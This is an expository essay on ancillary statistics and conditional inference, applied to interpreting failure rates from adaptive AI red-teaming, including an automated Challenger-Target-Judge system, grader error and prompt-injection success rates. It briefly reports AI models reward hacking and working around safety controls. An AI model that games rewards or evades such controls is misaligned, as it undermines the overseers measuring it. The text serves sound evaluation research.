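# Ancillary statistics and valid inference when red-teaming prompts are chosen from earlier results

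## Adaptive red-teaming and the failure rate it is meant to estimate

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it misbehave. A tester, either a person or another AI model, sends prompts that could draw out dangerous instructions, false claims or unsafe actions, and a grader marks each response as safe or as a failure. Developers fix the weaknesses these tests uncover. Increasingly, they also publish the fraction of responses graded as failures, as evidence of how safe the model is.

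That fraction is hard to interpret because red-teamers seldom fix their prompts in advance. They usually try more of what has just worked. Statisticians since Ronald Fisher have argued over when an inference should treat some feature of the data as given. The usual candidate is an ancillary statistic, a function of the data whose probability distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity. Whether that idea helps with adaptively chosen prompts depends on which of several quantities called the "failure rate" the tester wants to know.

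### A campaign, probe by probe

A probe is one prompt sent to the model, together with its graded response. A campaign is the sequence of probes in one exercise. The selection rule is whatever determines the next prompt, when to stop and what to report. It is adaptive if it uses earlier outcomes.

Suppose a tester has two categories of prompt, A (harmful requests wrapped in role-play) and B (everyday questions). The tester starts with A, stays in the same category after a failure, switches after a safe response, and stops after eight probes. If the results are A safe, B safe, A failure, A failure, A safe, B safe, A failure, A safe, the tester has sent six probes to A and two to B, and reports three failures in eight probes, or 37.5%. Had the third response been safe, the fourth probe would have gone to B, and the reported fraction would have come from a different mix of prompts.

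Automated systems do this on a larger scale. Some repeatedly revise a single attack prompt based on the model's replies, some train an attacking model on its own successes, and some divide their tests among categories of risk. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the last kind, built at Microsoft Research. A model called the Challenger writes each prompt, the Target is the model under test, and a third model, the Judge, grades the responses. The system first goes through twelve risk categories, including prompt injection, hallucination and excessive refusal. It then chooses categories mainly by Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing effort among options whose rewards are unknown. For each category, with *f* failures in *n* probes, the system draws a random number from the Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, and it sends the next probe to the category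 with the highest draw. Two failures in four probes give draws averaging 0.5. No failures in four give draws averaging about 0.17, so a category with that record is still chosen occasionally. The Challenger also receives excerpts of recent responses with their scores, so earlier outcomes affect the wording of a prompt as well as its category.

In one run of 99 rounds, the first twelve probes found no failures and the thirteenth found one. From the thirteenth on, 58 of the 87 probes went to two categories.

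Zhang and colleagues compared adaptive probing with replay of 4,090 stored test prompts in three families. Their most detailed figures are for the smallest family, 76 cases drawn mostly from catalogues of known threats, with Kimi K2.6 as the Target throughout. Failure rates on replay ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on which of seven models did the grading. Across the 49 adaptive runs, one for each pairing of seven Challengers with seven Judges, they ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. When GPT-5.5 wrote the prompts, the rate was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as Judge and 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both Judges had found a 4.1% failure rate on the replayed prompts. In this system, the Judge's verdicts determine what counts as a failure and also steer the search.

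Zhang and colleagues state that these rates describe what the search discovered and do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment. They give no confidence intervals, but they argue that the rates are stable because, with GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the average across the seven Judges moved only from 57.73% to 57.83% between 225 and 285 cases. This stability is only weak reassurance, because once a search has settled on the categories it samples most, its running average will also settle, at a level that depends on those categories.

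### Four quantities with one name

Suppose category A makes up 1% of user prompts and the model fails on 30% of them, while category B makes up the other 99% and the model fails on 0.1% of them. After finding many failures in A, the red team sends 90% of its probes there.

| Quantity | What it averages over | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Category failure rate | Prompts within one category | 30% for A, 0.1% for B |
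| Deployment-weighted rate | Categories, in proportion to use | About 0.4% |
| Average over the prompts tried | The probes of one campaign | About 27% |
| Existence of a failure | Nothing: a single failure settles it | Yes |

The deployment-weighted rate is 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00399. The campaign's expected average is 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.2701, about 68 times as large. The gap comes from the campaign's mix of prompts, so a longer campaign with the same mix would only estimate the 27% more precisely. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the failure rate. A million queries would therefore produce about 4,000 failures, but a developer who used the campaign's average would plan for about 270,000.

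A category's failure rate also depends on how one draws prompts within the category. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewriting a harmful query could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. The failure rate of role-play prompts therefore has no definite value until someone specifies how to draw them. A Challenger that keeps improving its wording changes the distribution its prompts come from, and so changes the failure rate.

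An evaluator can estimate the deployment-weighted rate directly by sampling real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled recent ChatGPT conversations uniformly, had a candidate model write the next response in each, and graded the results. In the categories where a comparison was possible, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The rival method, which used prompts OpenAI had selected because they had induced misbehaviour before, was right 54% of the time.

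Uniform sampling also has problems. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of one form of reward hacking (earning a good score by an unintended shortcut) but observed 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. Any practical-sized sample of ordinary traffic will also miss very rare failures, which is a large part of why red-teamers search for them. A tester who knows each prompt's probability of selection under the rule can reweight the results of a targeted campaign to estimate the failure rate in deployment.

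Many published tables contain the average over the prompts tried. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time on 61 malicious coding requests, each run ten times, so its failure rate on that list was 9.7%. According to the same document, certain workarounds of safety controls occurred in under 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored in internal use. The ratio of these figures would be meaningless because they measure different behaviours. They also have different kinds of denominator, since the first rate is calculated over a list that somebody wrote and the second over actual work.

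Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that zero failures on test prompts gives no upper bound on the deployment failure rate unless one assumes some link between the test prompts and the prompts users send. Without such a link, all the failures could come from kinds of prompts that the test almost never samples but users almost always send.

Adaptive search is best suited to the remaining question, whether any failure exists. One verified failure answers it, however the tester found it. That failure doesn't show how often failures occur, a limit that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also notes for red-teaming in general. Whether a search finds a failure also depends heavily on how long it runs. VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, involving prompt injection, an instruction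 hidden in material that the model reads while working. Against a system that operates a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, and at least once in 78.6% of cases by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 25 attempts would already produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. The lower figure after 200 attempts suggests that the cases differ widely, with the attack succeeding almost at once in some and hardly ever in others.

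### When two rates can be compared, and what a failure is

Reported failure rates in red-teaming are usually called attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that together suffice for a difference between two such rates to support the claim that one model is safer or one attack stronger. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities, the estimands, be worth comparing. Measurement validity requires that the reported rates measure those quantities. To define an estimand, an evaluator has to state what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals the prompts represent, and what resources and access the attacker has.

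Chouldechova and colleagues' leading example of incoherence is an earlier study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study drew 392 responses to each of its own attack's prompts, picked the one that looked most harmful, and counted the prompt as a success if that response succeeded. The rival got one response per prompt. If an attack has a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 responses will succeed about 98% of the time, so most of the advantage could come from repetition alone. Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 50 responses to each unmodified prompt from Llama 2 7B at a high randomness setting, and reached 83% success. The best specialised attack in a published comparison had reached 88%, under a slightly different grader.

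Validity can fail at the prompts. Among ten supposedly harmful "political activities" prompts in one published set, they found a single one whose answer would clearly break the policy in question. It can also fail at the grader. If the true failure rate is α, the reported rate averages

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the grader catches and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. In their illustration two models both fail exactly half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the errors fall differently. For rare failures the false alarms take over. With a true rate of 0.4%, a grader that catches 90% of failures and flags 1% of safe responses will report about 1.4% on average.

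Chouldechova and colleagues do not impose all these requirements on red-teaming that serves only to show that a failure is possible. The requirements apply once someone reports a failure rate and uses it to make a comparison.

The formula assumes that "real failure" has a definite meaning, but Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that researchers often don't specify one. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took one from an earlier dataset, classifier or grading prompt. Wan and colleagues then ran eight graders from this literature on identical outputs. On 1,040 responses to one attack, split between two Llama models, the measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. Changing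 only the cutoff on one grader's five-point scale lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

Two graders disagreed about which model was weaker. One gave failure rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3; the other gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the second difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and much of it came from the grader wrongly flagging refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point. Still, the eight graders were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and all the variation in their failure rates came from the other 112. In an adaptive campaign, verdicts on borderline responses like those also determine where the next probes go. Statistically correcting for the choice of prompts does not fix a bad definition of failure.

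### Some statistical vocabulary

A parameter is a fixed, unknown number that governs the data, such as *p*, the failure rate of category A. The bias of an estimate is its average over many repetitions minus the parameter. Even a simple adaptive rule can produce bias. Suppose a tester sends one probe to A, stops if the response is safe, sends one more if it is a failure, and then reports the fraction of failures. With *p* = 0.3, the reported fraction is 0 with probability 0.7, one half with probability 0.21 and 1 with probability 0.09, so its average is 0.195, which is too low. If the tester instead stops after a failure and sends a second probe after a safe response, the average is 0.405, which is too high. The stopping rule causes all of the bias, since in both cases the tester draws from the same prompts and grades the responses correctly.

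A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure meant to contain the parameter with a stated frequency over repetitions, and coverage is the frequency the procedure achieves. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 independent probes gives an exact 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. If the true rate is 0.6%, the bound falls below this rate only when all 520 responses are safe, which happens 0.994^520 ≈ 4.4% of the time, so coverage is 95.6%. But if a tester ran batches of 520 until one had no failures, and reported only that batch, coverage at the same true rate would be zero.

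The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the parameter. Ten independent probes of A with three failures, in a given order, have likelihood *p*³(1 − *p*)⁷, where *p* is the failure rate. That is 0.0022 at *p* = 0.3 and 0.00048 at *p* = 0.1, so the data favour 0.3 by a factor of about 4.6. When failures are rare, the ratio can be close to 1 even after many probes. Kaur calculates that 520 probes with no failures are 0.77 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate.

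A sufficient statistic summarizes the data without losing any information about the parameter. In the ten probes just described, the count of failures is sufficient. Given three failures, each of the 120 possible orders has probability 1/120 whatever the value of *p*, so knowing the order adds no information about *p*.

Fisher information measures how precisely we can expect to estimate the failure rate *p* from the data. It is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true value, and for *n* independent probes it equals *n*/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. Ten probes at *p* = 0.3 give 47.6. The standard error, the typical distance between the observed fraction and the true rate, is one over the square root of the information, which is 0.145 in this case. A thousand probes at *p* = 0.001 give a standard error of about 0.001, as large as the rate itself. In an adaptive campaign, the *n* for each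 category depends on earlier outcomes, so it is no longer obvious whether to use the actual *n* or its average over all the campaigns that might have occurred.

### Valid for which quantity, and over which repetitions?

Bias and coverage are defined over repetitions of a study, so the analyst must specify what would be repeated. This choice matters even for fixed tests. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates may be similar, but the second needs a wider interval because it must account for variation in which questions are drawn as well as in the model's answers.

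In an adaptive campaign, one can also repeat the selection rule, so that different outcomes lead to different prompts. Kaur takes this view, and so counts a hundred probes as one trial if an expert chose each after seeing the last result. A second trial means starting again with a new operator or random seed and nothing carried over. That is the right count for asking whether a procedure breaks a given model. It seems too low for estimating category failure rates, since a hundred graded responses hold more information than a single yes or no. The difficulty is extracting that information without treating the probes as independent draws from a fixed list.

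One could also compute error rates over a narrower set of hypothetical campaigns, those with the same design record. The design record consists of which prompts the tester chose, in what order and number, and when testing stopped, but not the outcomes. In the eight-probe campaign it is the sequence A, B, A, A, A, B, A, A. Statisticians call the collection of possible data sets used in such a calculation a reference set, and they usually justify narrowing it on the grounds that the feature held fixed is ancillary. For an adaptive campaign, we therefore need to know whether the design record is ancillary, and whether an interval computed with the record held fixed keeps its stated coverage for the category failure rates or for the deployment-weighted rate built from them.

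## Cox's argument for conditioning, and relevant subsets

The distribution of an ancillary statistic does not depend on the unknown parameter, so the statistic alone carries no information about the parameter. It can still indicate how informative the rest of the data are.

Suppose a red team tosses a coin before testing a model. After heads it sends 100 probes from one fixed category, and after tails it sends 10,000. The number of probes is ancillary, because the coin lands heads half the time whether the model fails often or rarely. If the true failure rate is 1%, the standard error is about one percentage point with 100 probes and a tenth of a point with 10,000. A tester who sent 100 probes would be sensible to quote the standard error for 100, rather than for 5,050, the average of the two possible numbers. This means computing error rates only over hypothetical repetitions in which the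 coin also lands heads, which statisticians call conditioning on the number of probes.

Ronald Fisher introduced ancillary statistics in *Theory of statistical estimation* (1925). In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he wrote that they give no information about the parameter's value but "tell us how good an estimate we have made of it". He compared their role to that of sample size, and added that they are useful only when samples of the same size can differ in how much information they supply.

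Fisher's example was a study of criminals with a twin of the same sex. Of 13 criminals with an identical twin, 10 had a twin with a conviction, compared with only 2 of 17 with a non-identical twin. Fisher wanted to know how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. He asked his audience to grant that the row and column totals (13 and 17 pairs, 12 convicted twins and 18 unconvicted) give no information by themselves about whether the two groups differ. He then considered only the 13 possible tables with those totals. If the groups do not differ, a split at least this lopsided has a probability of about 1 in 2,150, and the calculation does not require the unknown overall rate of conviction.

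Ghosh, Reid and Fraser (2010), in *Ancillary Statistics*, identify two closely related motives in Fisher's work. He wanted to recover information that a single estimate discards, and to make error rates refer to cases like the one at hand. According to Zabell (1992), Fisher's early papers used unconditional sampling probabilities, and he turned to conditioning after he ran into trouble with his "fiducial" argument, an attempt to derive a probability distribution for a parameter without assuming one beforehand.

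### Two instruments and a coin

*Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) gives the best-known argument for conditioning. An experimenter wants to learn an unknown quantity θ and can take one measurement. The experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose between two instruments. Both give normally distributed readings centred on θ, but one is far less precise. The experimenter knows each instrument's standard deviation and which one was used.

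Suppose we want to test θ = 0 against a particular positive value of θ, roughly as large as the imprecise instrument's standard deviation. The test should wrongly reject θ = 0 no more than 5% of the time. The obvious method, called the conditional test, is to reject when the reading exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of the instrument that produced it, since a normally distributed reading exceeds that limit 5% of the time when θ = 0.

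It is not the most powerful test, the one most likely to reject θ = 0 when the alternative is true. With the precise instrument, the readings expected under the two hypotheses are so far apart that the experimenter can require a reading 5 standard deviations above 0 before rejecting θ = 0 and still almost never miss a real effect. This uses almost none of the permitted overall error rate of 5%, so the imprecise instrument can have an error rate of nearly 10%, which lowers its cut-off to about 1.28 standard deviations. The table gives the results for standard deviations of 100 and 1, with θ = 100 as the alternative.

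| | Imprecise instrument | Precise instrument | Average over the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional test: cut-off | 164 | 1.64 | |
| False rejections when θ = 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Correct rejections when θ = 100 | 26% | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| Unconditional test: cut-off | 128 | 5 | |
| False rejections when θ = 0 | 10% | Nearly 0% | 5% |
| Correct rejections when θ = 100 | 39% | Nearly 100% | 69% |

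If the coin selects the imprecise instrument and the reading is 140, the unconditional test rejects θ = 0 at the 5% level, even though that instrument gives a reading of at least 140 about 8% of the time when θ is 0. If the precise instrument is selected and gives a reading of 3, the unconditional test does not reject, even though a reading that high would occur only about once in 740 trials if θ were 0. In both cases the result depends on what might have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

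Cox accepted the unconditional test if the aim is a rule with certain long-run properties, though he doubted that anyone should want those properties here. He wrote that the test "is surely no good" for learning from the data in hand. The experimenter knows that the reading came from the imprecise instrument, so the better instrument that the coin did not select does not affect what the reading means.

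Fraser (2004), in *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference*, applied the example of the two instruments to confidence intervals. The conditional 95% intervals extend 196 units either side of the reading for the imprecise instrument and 1.96 for the precise one. Intervals extending 164 and 5 units also cover θ 95% of the time overall, and are about 15% shorter on average. But their coverage is only 90% for the imprecise instrument, against nearly 100% for the precise one. Fraser imagined a consultant who advertises 95% intervals that are shorter than the competition's. The consultant achieves this by giving clients with imprecise instruments intervals that are too short for 95% coverage, and clients with precise instruments intervals that are longer than necessary.

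### Inference, decisions and the formal definition

Cox's verdict depends on a distinction between inferences and decisions. He defined a statistical inference as a statement about a population, made from given observations, with a measure of its uncertainty. A decision also takes into account the losses from being wrong and any prior knowledge. He thought it irrational to act without considering these, but useful to settle first what the data show, since people often disagree about losses and prior beliefs. The failure rate a red team reports usually has to serve as an inference in this sense, because the developer, a regulator and a customer may all use it with different things at stake.

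Cox recommended comparing the observed data only with possible data sets that resemble them in every respect that does not help distinguish between values of the parameter θ. To make this precise, he started from the minimal sufficient statistic *m*, the shortest of the sufficient statistics for θ. Suppose *m* splits into two parts, *m* = (*t*, *a*), where the distribution of *a* does not depend on θ and *a* includes as much of *m* as it can while keeping that property. Then *a* is the ancillary statistic, and inferences about θ should use the distribution of *t* given the observed value of *a*. In the example, *m* consists of the reading and the identity of the instrument, and the identity is *a*.

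Starting from the minimal sufficient statistic excludes irrelevant detail. The last digit of a probe's timestamp may well have a distribution that does not depend on the failure rate, but it is not part of the minimal sufficient statistic, so under Cox's definition there is no reason to condition on it. Cox assumed that *m* can be split in only one way. Sometimes it can be split in several, and Debabrata Basu's criticism focused on the resulting choice between ancillaries.

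Many problems also involve a second unknown quantity that is of no interest in itself. Cox extended his definition to some of these, and one of his examples applies directly to rare failures. Suppose an old and a new model handle equal amounts of traffic, and their failure counts follow Poisson distributions (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events) with means φ and φθ. The evaluator wants to know θ, the ratio of the new model's failure rate to the old one's. The total number of failures has mean φ(1 + θ), so it is not strictly ancillary. But since φ is unknown, a high total could be due to a large φ just as well as a large θ. Cox therefore conditioned on the total. Suppose the old model failed three times and the new one nine. If their failure rates are equal, the probability that the new model accounts for at least nine of the twelve failures is the probability of at least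 nine heads in twelve tosses of a fair coin, which is 7.3%. The evaluator can calculate this without knowing φ.

The conditionality principle is the general rule that inference should be conditional on an ancillary statistic. Lehmann and Scholz show in *Ancillarity* that every ancillary statistic has the mathematical structure of a coin toss between experiments, even when nobody tosses a coin. Chance first picks the statistic's value, with probabilities that do not involve the parameter, and that value determines which experiment produces the remaining data. They also note that conditional methods can be less efficient than unconditional ones in small samples, though the difference typically disappears as samples grow. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum showed that the conditionality principle, together with the rule that inferences should depend only on a sufficient statistic, implies that inferences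 should depend on the data only through the likelihood.

### Betting against a confidence level

Cox's objection to the unconditional test appeals to what seems relevant. Fisher had already looked for a sharper criterion. Casella recounts in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* that Fisher held a probability statement to be sound only if nobody can recognize a subset of cases in which a different probability would apply. Fisher used this criterion against B. L. Welch's test for comparing the means of two normal populations with unequal variances. He showed that Welch's test rejected a true hypothesis more often than its stated error rate among samples whose two observed variances were equal.

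Robert Buehler in 1959 and G. K. Robinson in the 1970s used bets to formalize the idea. Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, describe an inspector who sees the data and a 95% interval but doesn't know the parameter. She may object to the interval or let it pass. An objection wins her $1 if the parameter lies outside the interval and costs her about 5.3 cents if it lies inside. If coverage is exactly 95% and she objects every time, she breaks even on average. If she can find a rule for objecting that makes money on average whatever the parameter is, the stated 95% poorly describes the uncertainty in the cases where she objects.

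Müller and Norets apply this to Cox's example, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 for the two instruments. Their intervals extend 2.58 standard deviations either side of the reading for the precise instrument and 1.70 for the imprecise one. These intervals cover θ 95% of the time overall and are shorter on average than the usual ones. The inspector should object whenever the coin selects the imprecise instrument, because its intervals cover θ only about 91% of the time. She then gains about 4 cents per objection on average, whatever the value of θ.

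The set of readings from the imprecise instrument is a relevant subset. In general, take an interval *C* with stated level γ, and a set *A* of possible data sets that an observer can recognize from the data alone. *A* is a relevant subset with negative bias if there is some fixed ε > 0 such that

P(*C* contains θ, given data in *A*) ≤ γ − ε for every θ.

With positive bias, coverage is at least γ + ε for every θ. The bound must hold for every θ because the inspector does not know θ and can't adjust her bets to it. Almost any feature of the data will raise coverage for some values of θ and lower it for others, which gives her nothing to exploit. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) gives an example where an interval's coverage changes as one selects pairs of measurements that disagree more. Neither the pairs that disagree most nor those that disagree least meet Buehler's condition for every θ,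 but an approximate calculation indicates that a set combining both extremes can.

The margin ε matters too. Student's *t* interval, the standard interval for a normal mean with unknown variance, covers more often than stated in samples whose mean is small compared with their spread, so it must cover less often than stated in all other samples. But Robinson proved that there is no recognizable subset in which the interval's coverage falls below the stated level by a fixed margin for all parameter values. He concluded that banning every shortfall would be too strict, because it would rule out even the *t* interval, and that banning only shortfalls with a fixed margin was about right.

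### Two observations from an interval of length 1

In Cox's example someone has to choose the shorter intervals deliberately, but a relevant subset can also arise with an interval that looks natural. One example uses two independent observations, each uniformly distributed on an interval of length 1 centred on the unknown θ. Each falls below θ with probability one half, so they fall on opposite sides of θ half the time. The interval from the smaller to the larger is therefore a 50% confidence interval for θ.

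Let *R* be the distance between the two observations. Its distribution does not depend on θ, because a change in θ moves both observations by the same amount, so *R* is ancillary. For a given *R*, as Fraser sets out, the midpoint of the observations is uniformly distributed within (1 − *R*)/2 of θ. The interval contains θ when the midpoint is within *R*/2 of it, which has probability

*R*/(1 − *R*) if *R* is less than 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

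When two observations are 0.1 apart, the interval between them contains θ with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. When they are more than 0.5 apart, the interval always contains θ, because they cannot both fall on the same side of it. This happens in a quarter of samples. Coverage averages one third in the rest, so overall coverage is 50%.

An inspector betting at even odds should bet that the interval misses θ whenever *R* is below one third. This happens in five out of nine samples on average, and the interval then contains θ only 20% of the time, whatever the value of θ.

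The natural interval is also widest when the observations determine θ most precisely. If the observations are 3.2 and 3.3, θ could be anywhere from 2.8 to 3.7, yet the interval is only 0.1 long. If they are 3.1 and 4.0, θ must lie between 3.5 and 3.6, yet the interval is 0.9 long. Conditioning on *R* corrects this. The interval that extends (1 − *R*)/4 either side of the midpoint contains θ half the time for every *R*, and it gets shorter as the observations move apart. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that the conditional answer agrees with a Bayesian one based on a standard uninformative prior.

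Welch used a similar example in 1939 to argue against conditioning, on the grounds that conditional intervals are not the best by measures such as power. Fraser worked out the best intervals at a stated confidence level of 75%. The most powerful interval sometimes contains every value of θ that the data allow, so in those cases it is certain to contain the true one. The interval with the shortest average length is empty, and therefore wrong, a quarter of the time. Fraser took these results as a reason to distrust the optimality criteria. That seems the better reading, since an evaluator could hardly give a developer an empty interval for a failure rate and claim 75% confidence in it.

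### Neyman's reply

Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937, wrote that the 95% probability concerns samples the statistician has yet to draw. Once a sample has given limits of 1 and 2, for example, the parameter either lies between them or does not, so the probability that it does is either 0 or 1. Neyman justified the method by its long-run performance. A statistician who always follows it will make correct statements about 95% of the time, even if each problem concerns a different parameter. He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank will win but learns nothing about the gamblers' bets from seeing where the ball has stopped.

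Forty years later, Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics*, complained that colleagues still thought error rates made sense only for endless repetitions of the same experiment. He applied them to all human research, from astronomy to traffic. Across all of it, the frequency of false rejections will be close to the average of the error rates that researchers adopted.

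The reply is correct, and it matters to a regulator who reads hundreds of safety reports and cares about the proportion that are wrong, but it isn't a reason to prefer the unconditional test. If coverage is 95% for each instrument, it is also 95% on average over the coin toss. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) proves that conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage in general, and gives an example where the converse fails. A follower of Neyman can therefore use Cox's conditional test and keep the long-run guarantee, though with some loss of power or intervals that are longer on average.

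*Confidence as Forecast* (2026), a defence of the long-run view, treats a confidence level as a forecast of whether the interval contains the parameter. It scores forecasts with a rule that rewards honest probabilities, and it favours betting at the overall coverage over betting at the "degenerate" conditional probability of 0 or 1. But there are useful probabilities between those two options. In the uniform example, a forecaster who doesn't know θ can always say 50%, with an average squared error of 0.25, or can look at *R* and say *R*/(1 − *R*), or 100% when *R* exceeds 0.5, which reduces the error to about 0.11.

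Casella argued that an interval should perform well both before and after the data are seen, because people will interpret it after seeing the data whatever the theory permits. He retold an example of Basu's in which the long-run guarantee is plainly not enough. Adapted to a failure rate, the example has an evaluator who sends no probes and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is between 0.05 and 0.95, the evaluator reports that the failure rate is between 0 and 100%. If it is below 0.05, the evaluator reports a rate under 1%, and if it is above 0.95, a rate of at least 1%. The report is correct 95% of the time for any model. Casella also warned that poor coverage in a recognizable subset isn't always a serious criticism, since the subset may be one that nobody would sensibly use as a reference set. Neither he nor Fisher had a general method for finding the right reference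 set.

Müller and Norets measure how bad an interval is by how much the inspector can win by betting against it. Her largest average gain against a 95% interval is 5 cents per data set, which she achieves when the procedure reports all possible values 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise. In Cox's example her advantage is limited, because it vanishes once the odds are set for a coverage of about 91% or less. They also build on a result by Buehler, Robinson and others, who showed that she has no winning strategy against an interval exactly when it contains a Bayesian interval of the same level for some prior distribution.

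One of their examples shows how an ordinary calculation can go wrong near a boundary. If a parameter must be positive, an analyst might compute the usual 95% interval and cut off the part below zero. The coverage is still 95%, but the interval is sometimes empty or extremely short. The same thing can happen when an evaluator estimates a low failure rate by subtracting a grader's expected false alarms. An unlucky sample with few alarms gives a negative estimate, and the short part of the interval left above zero looks like very precise evidence of safety.

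Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, replace the inspector with a betting market. Buehler's and Robinson's bettor profits only on average over many bets. In a market where other traders have noticed the relevant subset, she can profit from a single bet by buying at the interval's stated confidence level and selling at the conditional probability. They illustrate this with a discrete version of the uniform example, in which two observations each equal θ − 1, θ or θ + 1 with equal probability. The interval between them contains θ in seven cases out of nine, or 78%. It always contains θ when the observations differ, but only a third of the time when they are equal. Anyone who sees 3 and 5 knows that θ is 4, so 78 cents is too low a price for a bet that pays a dollar if the interval contains θ.

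Pawitan and colleagues also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, an interval that conditions on a maximal ancillary has correct coverage and leaves no relevant subsets, so no further conditioning is needed. A maximal ancillary is one that no other ancillary statistic refines. The exact result is for continuous data. Failure counts are discrete, so their coverage can match the stated level only approximately.

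### Random graders and fixed pools

Some evaluations have the same structure as Cox's example. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from one category and tosses a coin to decide which of two graders will grade the responses. The careful grader makes no errors. The noisy grader catches 80% of failures but also flags 20% of safe responses, and the evaluator knows both rates. With the noisy grader, the evaluator corrects the reported failure rate by subtracting 0.20 and dividing by 0.60, the difference between the two rates.

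If the true failure rate is 2%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points with the careful grader and 4.2 with the noisy one. The coin toss does not depend on the failure rate, so the grader's identity is ancillary, and the evaluator should report the margin for the grader who did the work. The standard errors differ by a factor of nearly 5, so the intervals that Müller and Norets criticize apply here almost unchanged. An evaluator could quote 1.1 points for the careful grader and 3.7 for the noisy one, keep 95% coverage overall and report a smaller average margin. But developers whose models went to the noisy grader would then get intervals with about 91% coverage. Lehmann and Scholz describe Cox's example similarly, with a coin that assigns a task to one of two workers, and observe that conditioning matters most when the workers differ greatly in quality.

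Conditioning can change the estimate as well as its margin of error. Suppose a fixed pool of prompts is 10% category A, where the model fails 30% of the time, and 90% category B, where it fails 0.1% of the time. The failure rate over the pool is 3.1%. An evaluator draws 100 prompts at random and gets 15 from A. The number of A prompts is ancillary, since it depends only on the pool and the random draw. Over all possible draws, the plain fraction of failures averages 3.1%, but over draws with 15 A prompts it averages 4.6%. The evaluator can correct this by computing the failure rate separately in each category and weighting the results by 10% and 90%. That estimate averages 3.1% for any number of A prompts, as long as both categories appear.

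Similarly, statisticians usually treat the values of the explanatory variable in a regression as fixed, even if those values arose by chance. Aldrich recounts in *Fisher and Regression* that Fisher later justified this practice by ancillarity, and Cox listed it among his examples. In the pool, the category is the explanatory variable and failure is the outcome.

An evaluator should not condition on every ancillary statistic. The exact list of prompts drawn is also ancillary, but conditioning on it removes the random draw from the calculation. Lehmann and Scholz note that this largely defeats the purpose of randomizing. The evaluator could still describe how the model behaves on those 100 prompts, but would need an assumption linking them to the rest of the pool to say anything about the others, such as that prompts within a category are interchangeable.

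All these cases assume that the feature was determined without regard to the outcomes. Suppose the evaluator looks at the first response and calls in the careful grader only if it is a failure. The chance of getting the careful grader now equals the failure rate, so the grader's identity is no longer ancillary. If the failure rate is 2% and the careful grader marks ten responses, including the one that prompted the call, the fraction of failures will average 11.8%. An adaptive selection rule creates this kind of dependence by design at every step.

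The premise can also fail when everyone believes it holds. Neyman (1977) described Whitetop, a five-year American cloud-seeding trial whose reports called it "properly randomized in the statistical sense". Rainfall was about 20% lower on days with seeding than on other days, over an area larger than the United Kingdom. But Neyman and his colleagues found that on seeding days there was less rain even before seeding began, in areas 90 to 180 miles away and partly upwind. Seeding could not have caused that, and chance was a very unlikely explanation. Neyman suspected that crews had sometimes cancelled flights on stormy mornings that had been randomly assigned to seeding. He recommended that whoever pays for an important experiment should audit the randomization as they do the accounts or, better still, monitor it as it happens.

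## Basu's problem: more than one ancillary statistic

In Cox's example it is obvious what to hold fixed, because the instrument was chosen by a coin toss. But the general advice to condition on the ancillary assumes that a problem has a largest ancillary statistic, from which an analyst could compute every other. Debabrata Basu, of the Indian Statistical Institute in Calcutta, showed in *The Family of Ancillary Statistics* (1959) that there usually isn't one. In *Recovery of ancillary information* (1964) he examined how this affects Fisher's advice.

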